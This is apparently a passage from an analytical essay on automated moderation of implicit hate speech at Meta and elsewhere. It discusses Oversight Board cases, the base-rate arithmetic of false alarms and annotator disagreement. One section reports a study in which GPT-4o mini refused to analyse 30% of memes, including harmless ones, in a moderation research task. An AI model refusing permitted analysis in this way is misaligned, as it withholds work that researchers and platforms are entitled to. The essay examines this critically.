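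Meanwhile, on 7 January 2025, Meta had renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and changed its guidance to reviewers, which no longer banned statements about what a group does, even if they concern the whole group. Calling the members of a religion "killers" still breaks the rules, but saying that they "kill" does not. This distinction is very hard to apply to pictures, because a picture can easily show people attacking a child but not whether they are attackers by nature. The Board decided that the picture of the toddler broke both the old and new rules, but complained that the distinction was confusing.

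Refugees and migrants also have less protection than other groups. Meta bans the most severe attacks on them, such as calling them terrorists, but not the attacks it places in its second tier. It wants to leave room for political speech, since people sometimes use insulting language or call for exclusion when they discuss immigration.

In September 2026, the Oversight Board split over a realistic fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, who appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women" (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The video's explicit claim, that she said this, is false. It also conveys an accusation against refugees, though her words only concede it in passing. Meta held that the accusation was about some refugees, but the majority of the Board thought it was about refugees as a group and ordered the video's removal.

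A minority of the Board thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views and not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. This reading is reasonable, since the joke mocks a politician for excusing anything. But a post can have two targets, and the joke works only if the audience finds it natural to associate refugees with rape. The Board members all knew the references and still disagreed about what the video implied, so more background knowledge would not give an automated system a single right answer to learn.

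### Waiting for complaints

Until Meta's January 2025 changes, its software searched for hateful posts and removed them without waiting for user reports. According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), removals now depend on reports from users and escalations from partner organisations. Meta makes exceptions for countries in crisis and for some specific threats. It has its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to reduce wrongful removals.

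Relying on users to report implicit hate could work well in principle, since hundreds of people understood the Knin video. But people who don't know a code won't report it, and people who enjoy it have no reason to. When someone does report a post, the reviewer also has to understand the code.

One post in the emoji decision, from Brazil, shows a film scene in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Added text labels the characters Real Madrid and Barcelona and mentions boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the caption is a monkey emoji. Nothing in the post mentions race, but together the parts compare Black players to monkeys. After the post was reported, Meta's classifier found no violation. A technical fault then sent it to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese, and another reviewer upheld the decision to leave it up on appeal.

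The other post was a comment under a video about racism that a user in Ireland had made. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, using emojis for the animals. Meta's classifier took no action because it could not identify the comment as English with enough confidence, a detection failure unrelated to hidden meaning. Although 62 people reported the comment, a human reviewer left it up on appeal. Meta removed both posts after the Board selected them.

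Blocking the emoji would not have been a sensible alternative. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with a monkey emoji on Facebook and Instagram over one year and found that most showed monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users posted it as an insult, others to condemn racism, and others apparently as a joke about themselves.

### Language models as a second opinion

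Meta told the Board that since January 2025 it has used large language models more widely as an extra layer of review. The models mainly recheck posts that other systems have already flagged for removal. This can prevent the removal of posts that a classifier flagged by mistake, but it does little to catch posts that the classifier missed.

Suppose the classifier flags 30 of 100 implicitly hateful posts, and the language model confirms 27 of those. Even a perfect language model could catch at most 30, because it never receives the other 70. Neither of the posts with monkey emojis went to a language model.

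Meta (2026) said in March that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years, and singled out severe violations such as scams. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company would rely less on outside contractors and was testing tools built on language models.

A month later, in its April 2026 reply to the emoji decision (Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*, 2025), Meta said that the advanced AI adapts better to cultural nuance and to changing code words, slang and emoji meanings. For now, Meta uses it alongside classifiers and human reviewers. Meta will also train the classifiers on posts the advanced AI has acted on, which could teach them new codes quickly but could also pass on the advanced AI's mistakes.

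The claim is plausible for codes, since language models in the tests described earlier could explain most in-group words when given enough examples. It is less plausible for videos whose scenes are each harmless, since leading models missed more than half of those cases. Meta's reply includes no detection rates for either.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, mostly welcomed the plans. They thought better models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions to users and spare human reviewers the worst material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results.

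The Oversight Board opened its own inquiry on 1 October 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the systems. It also asks for research on images, video and audio. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so its report should be better informed than most outside criticism. Because that access is confidential, readers may have to take some of the findings on trust.

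CyberWell, a nonprofit that collects antisemitic posts, sent the inquiry an example from Instagram. An AI-generated video shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Software could recognise Hitler and the camp without knowing the code, but both also appear in documentaries, so recognising them isn't enough to identify the post as antisemitic. CyberWell also wants Meta to test whether language models can handle disclaimers, as well as messages that users put in comments, usernames or sound.

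### What samples of antisemitic posts can show

Campaign groups have tried to measure how much antisemitic material stays online. The largest study of AI-generated posts is CyberWell's, which covers TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Facebook and X. Analysts checked each post against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, according to PPC Land's *AI generated antisemitism hit 30 million views as platforms fall behind* (2026). CyberWell (2026) collected 307 posts, rounded to 300 in its press release, which drew more than 30 million views and 2.8 million likes, comments and other engagements.

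That is about 100,000 views per post, so some of this material reaches a large audience. This average doesn't show how common such posts are or how many views a typical one gets, because CyberWell selected the posts and popular ones are easier to find. CyberWell also reports that 98.4% of the posts date from June 2025 or later, which it interprets as a sharp increase in volume. Better video generators make an increase likely, but the same pattern would appear if analysts had started looking harder in the summer of 2025.

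Most of the posts in this collection that platforms failed to remove were implicit. This would be good evidence that implicit posts survive longer if a much smaller share of the removed posts were implicit. A post can also be antisemitic by the Alliance's definition without breaking Meta's rules, and better detection would not lead Meta to remove such a post.

In November 2026, the Nexus Project, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. The group's researchers had opened a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was AI-generated and seemed to show Jews in a synagogue worshipping the Antichrist. Within an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. When the researchers reported videos, Instagram quickly replied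 that the videos did not break its rules.

This shows that a neutral search can lead to such a feed, but one account can't show how often that happens. The researchers also influenced the result by choosing which videos to watch. Running the same test with "church" and "mosque", on many accounts, would show whether searches about Jews are unusual in this way.

Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Algorithmic Escalation* (2026) reports a similar result from a slightly larger test. Researchers set up two accounts that followed only mainstream creators, one focused on wellness and the other on fitness. Over three days of 45-minute sessions in May 2026, both feeds moved from harmless videos to antisemitic ones. Neither account had a declared interest in Jews, so the result is more surprising than the Nexus Project's, but two accounts are a very small sample.

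The guide's descriptions of the posts may be more useful than the test. Some creators keep a video vague, leave commenters to state the antisemitic conclusion, then pin the comments they like. Others pair an ordinary tutorial, such as one about raw milk, with antisemitic pictures. To catch both, a system would have to examine the comments and the pictures as well as the speech.

Israel National News (2026) reports that the World Jewish Congress examined 754 posts submitted by members of Jewish communities across Europe between February 2025 and April 2026. About 60% of the posts came from Facebook and Instagram. In May 2026, 613 of the 754 were still online. The Jerusalem Post gives removal rates of about 19% for posts that someone had formally flagged to the platform and 18% for posts that nobody in the study had flagged.

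If flagging worked, the first figure ought to be much higher, especially since people presumably flag the posts they find worst. But the study did not assign posts to the two groups at random, and strangers may have flagged some of the posts counted as unflagged. Even if the groups were the same size, the difference between the two figures would have a margin of error of five or six points. The figures rule out a large benefit from flagging in this sample, but not a small one. They cover all kinds of antisemitic posts, with no separate rate for implicit or AI-generated ones.

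Removal rates in other samples are quite different. The Danish monitoring group AKVAH reported 234 posts on Facebook and TikTok in late 2025, and the platforms removed fewer than half of them. Israel National News describes a test by the Anti-Defamation League in early 2026 in which Instagram removed only 7% of the hateful and extremist posts that researchers reported. The groups chose different posts on different platforms, so these numbers can't show a trend or how common such posts are.

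A removal rate also doesn't show why a post stayed up. Instagram's software may never have examined the synagogue video before the researchers did, or may have mistaken it for a real service. A reviewer could also have understood the video and left it up, because it shows Jews doing something, and since January 2025 Meta's guidance has allowed statements about what a group does. Meta could find out which of these happened by having its reviewers and models write down what a post means before they decide whether it breaks a rule.

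## What filtering by implied meaning would cost in false alarms

Most of the failures at Meta were harmful posts that stayed up. A filter more sensitive to implied meaning would catch more of them, but it would also flag harmless posts. Because nearly all posts are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes.

### One harmful video in 1,000

Given a written policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 44.3% of the synthetic videos with harm spread over time and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the benign ones, according to Wang and colleagues. If a platform ran it on a million videos, 1,000 of them harmful in this way, then at these rates it would catch 443, miss 557, and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 4% of its 10,433 flags would be correct, because harmless videos outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

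The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful videos are. If one video in 50 is harmful, nearly half of the same filter's flags are correct. A platform might get closer to one in 50 by checking only videos that users have reported, though the harmless videos in that group would probably also look more suspicious.

Catching more of the harmful videos helps much less. The table assumes that a detector trained for the task, like Wang and colleagues' open models, catches 80% of harmful videos and still flags 1% of harmless ones.

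| Detection rate | Harmful videos | Harmful videos caught | Harmless videos flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 443 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 44.3% | 1 in 50 | 8,860 | 9,800 | 47% |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 80% | 1 in 50 | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |

If one video in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that caught every harmful video but also flagged about 1% of harmless ones would be right in only 9% of its flags. For half of its flags to be right, the trained detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, or one harmless video in 1,250.

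The 1.0% false alarm rate may be an overestimate for an ordinary feed, because the benign test videos dealt with sensitive subjects. Videos of cooking or football should cause fewer false alarms. Some of the errors may also have been correct verdicts marked wrong because of bad explanations. But on real videos from social media, Gemini caught only 35% of those with harm spread over time and got 2 of 122 benign ones wrong. At those rates, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

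### What zero false alarms can prove

Without a policy, GPT-5.4 flagged none of the 122 benign videos from social media. With the policy, it flagged one. A sample of 122 videos is too small to establish that the zero result solves the problem above.

If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless videos, the chance that it flags none of 122 is (1 − f)¹²². That chance is 29% when f is 1%, so a filter no better than the one in the example would often flag none of them. The chance falls to 5% when f reaches 2.4%. GPT-5.4's result is therefore compatible, by the usual 5% standard, with any false-alarm rate up to about 2.4%, or 24,000 false alarms in a million harmless videos.

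This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmless items tested. To show that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a platform would need to test about 3,000 harmless videos and get no false alarms. It would also have to draw them at random from its own feed, because videos that researchers select may be easier or harder to classify than typical ones.

### A full day of tweets

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but research on Twitter suggests it is reasonable. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. These figures cover only text and include open hatred, so hate that depends on combining harmless parts is probably rarer.

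The researchers then tested widely used classifiers on the tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which they tested with instructions only, had high recall but very low precision. The classifiers were better at ranking, with about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% that scored highest. If 0.29% of all tweets are hateful, the average rate, then about 4.5% of the tweets in that top group are hateful, which is very close to the invented example.

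Many of the other high-scoring tweets (38% of the top 0.5%) were rude without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hatred or depended on context.

### Whose posts the filters flag

False alarms affect some groups more than others. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, half of which were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. By contrast, on a collection of mostly implicit hate, Google's Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones.

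A single word in a meme can also trigger a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a neutral meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labeled hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".

People who argue against hatred often have to repeat it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the models struggled most with counter-speech such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Newer models still make this mistake. When Wang and Song tested four models in September 2026 for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misjudged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hatred to challenge it. Its explanations identified the quotation but still treated the words as objectionable. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) found that language models frequently misclassified posts against sexism, either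 as sexist or as neither sexist nor anti-sexist, and that sarcasm made the problem worse.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, and WildGuard, a safety filter, flagged all of these. Agreement between the systems and the community, measured by kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system agreed with the community less often than chance would predict.

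The comparison is somewhat unfair because WildGuard's makers designed it for requests to chatbots, and the annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. But telling a filter that reclaimed language is allowed didn't solve the problem. When Chance and Chang added this rule to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google filter, its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses and by 0.06 on hostile ones, but it didn't get better at telling them apart.

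The evidence on minority dialects is less direct. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested software that detects emotions, not hate. One classifier wrongly detected emotions 25% of the time on text with few features of African American Vernacular English and 60% of the time on text with many. The best models tended to wrongly detect anger and disgust. A hate filter that treats anger as a warning sign could make the same error, but the study didn't test whether any does.

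Many of these mistakes come from reacting to words instead of meaning, so a filter that accurately identified implied meaning should make fewer of them. Wang and Song's four models all had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless items) above 95%, but their remaining errors were uneven. Hy4 Preview, for instance, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identically worded statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

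### The memes that GPT-4o mini refused to discuss

A filter can also fail by refusing to judge a post. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on memes from the Hateful Memes training set, with the captions also supplied as text. They prompted it to describe the picture and the words, explain how they interact, then give a verdict. It refused to analyse 144 of 487 memes, or 30%.

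To find the cause, the researchers sent the image of each refused meme again with a neutral request to analyse it. GPT-4o mini refused 72 of the images and analysed the other 72. The researchers attributed the original refusals to the picture in the first group and to the text in the second. They conclude that separate filters for pictures and words stop the model before it can consider the two together. That would be the simplest filter from the first section, which flags a meme if either its picture or its text looks bad.

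The experiment doesn't establish that text alone caused the refusals the researchers attributed to it, because they never sent the text without the image. Some of those refusals may have come from the combination of text and image, or from the original prompt's questions about hate. Memes in this dataset also have their captions printed on the picture, so the image-only test probably still included the words.

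The evidence that GPT-4o mini refused harmless memes is clearer. One had the text "indians evolution after 15august1947", a reference to the date of India's independence, and the dataset labels it as not hateful. Selvanayagam and Kurti also describe refusals of a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing and a photograph of a Pride parade.

The reported totals imply that GPT-4o mini refused at least 31 harmless memes. The figures add up to 487 only if each refusal counts as a verdict of "hateful", as an appendix describes. On that count, the model flagged 217 memes, and 113 of them were hateful. It refused 144 memes, so even if it refused all 113 hateful ones, the other 31 must have been harmless. It flagged or refused 104 of the 362 harmless memes, or 29%.

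A platform would have to decide what to do with posts the model refuses to assess. Removing them all would remove harmless posts too, but allowing them would let anyone protect a hateful meme by adding something the model refuses to discuss. GPT-5 also refused many of the items in H-VLI, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

### When annotators disagree

All these error rates are measured against the annotators' labels, which are assumed to be correct. But annotators often disagree, especially when a meaning is only implied. Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed policy based on Twitter's rules, and agreement (kappa) was still only 0.50 when the annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

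Some researchers regard disagreement between annotators as noise, because people get tired, misread the rules or miss a reference. On this view, it makes sense to take a majority vote or discard the disputed items, as Sun and colleagues did for H-VLI. The Twitter data give this view some support. The lead researcher made a final check of every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. In one analysis of 423 hateful tweets, only one of the three annotators had labelled 169 of them as hate. If the final check was right, the other two annotators missed a violation in each of those 169. A sceptic could reply that the check only replaced three people's readings with one person's.

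The other view is that people disagree because posts mean different things to different audiences. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that annotators from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less than randomly formed groups did. Random disagreement wouldn't depend on the annotators' countries, so this is strong evidence that at least part of the disagreement reflects real differences between audiences.

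Annotators from different countries also label memes differently. *AHA-Memes* (2026) cites a comparison in which annotators from five countries agreed on 74% of labels, but those from the United States and India agreed on only 67%. *Multi3Hate* (2024), which had people from different cultures label the same memes, traces such disagreements to cultural factors, including different social norms.

The American and Indian labels agree on 67% of the memes, which limits how accurate any filter can be. A filter that gives each meme one verdict must contradict one country's label on the other 33%, so its average error rate across the two countries can't be lower than 16.5%, however accurately it interprets the memes. Training on majority-vote labels hides this limit because the data leave out the minority's reading.

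A platform could judge posts differently in different countries, but audiences also differ within a country. Asking the same annotators again after a few weeks would help separate careless mistakes from settled opinions, since the mistakes should change more often. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also asked raters how harmful they found each generated image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Such answers could identify posts that offend one group and puzzle everyone else, as dog whistles often do.

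### The case against removing speech for what it suggests

The false alarms and the disagreement both support a free-expression argument against removing posts for what they imply. Users can know in advance that a slur may break the rules, but not how a filter will classify an ambiguous picture. A filter set to catch more implied meanings will also flag more innocent posts, so cautious users avoid subjects that might be flagged.

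Hartmann and colleagues cite research finding that wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. People who discuss racism or disability from their own experience could be harmed the most. A ban on implied messages also gives those who enforce it more discretion to remove criticism they dislike.

The argument is convincing against automatic removal when only 4% of flags are right, but weaker as a case for leaving all implied hatred alone. Some implied hatred is clear, as the Knin cartoon was to the people who reported it. On Twitter in 2022, inaction was also a much more obvious problem than excessive removal of hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

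### What less drastic measures require

How certain a platform has to be depends on what it does with a flagged post. Let p be the probability that the post is harmful, B the harm that an action prevents if it is, and C the damage the action does if the post is harmless. The action does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (B + C).

If removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving a harmful one up, removal is justified only when the post is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If recommending the post to fewer people prevents half as much harm as removal but does a tenth of the damage to an innocent author, the threshold for that step is lower, at 0.1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%.

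The values are invented, but they show why milder measures need less certainty and why they still need some. At 4%, Gemini's flags would justify neither removal nor reduced reach.

The flags could justify asking a person to look. In Wang and colleagues' human check, viewers recognised about 96% of harmful videos and misjudged 3% of benign ones. A reviewer who did as well on the 10,433 flagged videos in the first example would confirm the flags on about 426 harmful videos and 313 harmless ones, so about 58% of the confirmed flags would be right. With three independent reviewers and a majority vote, about 94% would be right.

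Real reviewers would do worse, because a harmless video that misleads software may well mislead people too. Reviewers who follow the same instructions are also not independent of one another, as the 40 mistaken reviews of the Knin cartoon showed.

Human review is also expensive, though perhaps less than one might expect. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and three people review each of the top-ranked ones. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. Reviewers would not need to find every hateful tweet, because about 11% of them received 80% of the early engagement. Videos take longer to review than tweets, so these estimates don't directly apply to video.

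A system could reduce human review by sending people only the cases in which the software is unsure. This works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. But MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its mistakes, so most of those mistakes would never reach a reviewer.

Hartmann and colleagues list other options, including age limits, warnings, temporary holds and fact-checking labels. A context note does relatively little harm to an innocent author because it leaves the post up. It suits a misleading generalisation, such as the one viewers drew from the food-stamp clips, because it can give the actual fraud rate. It is less useful against an insult, and a note that wrongly accuses someone of hatred could do more damage than quietly showing the post to fewer people.

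Reduced reach is hard to notice, which is also its main drawback. Twitter's policy in 2022 allowed it, but Tonneau and colleagues could not observe it directly and had to look for its effects in engagement figures. People whose posts are limited can't easily see it either, and they have no decision to appeal unless the platform tells them.
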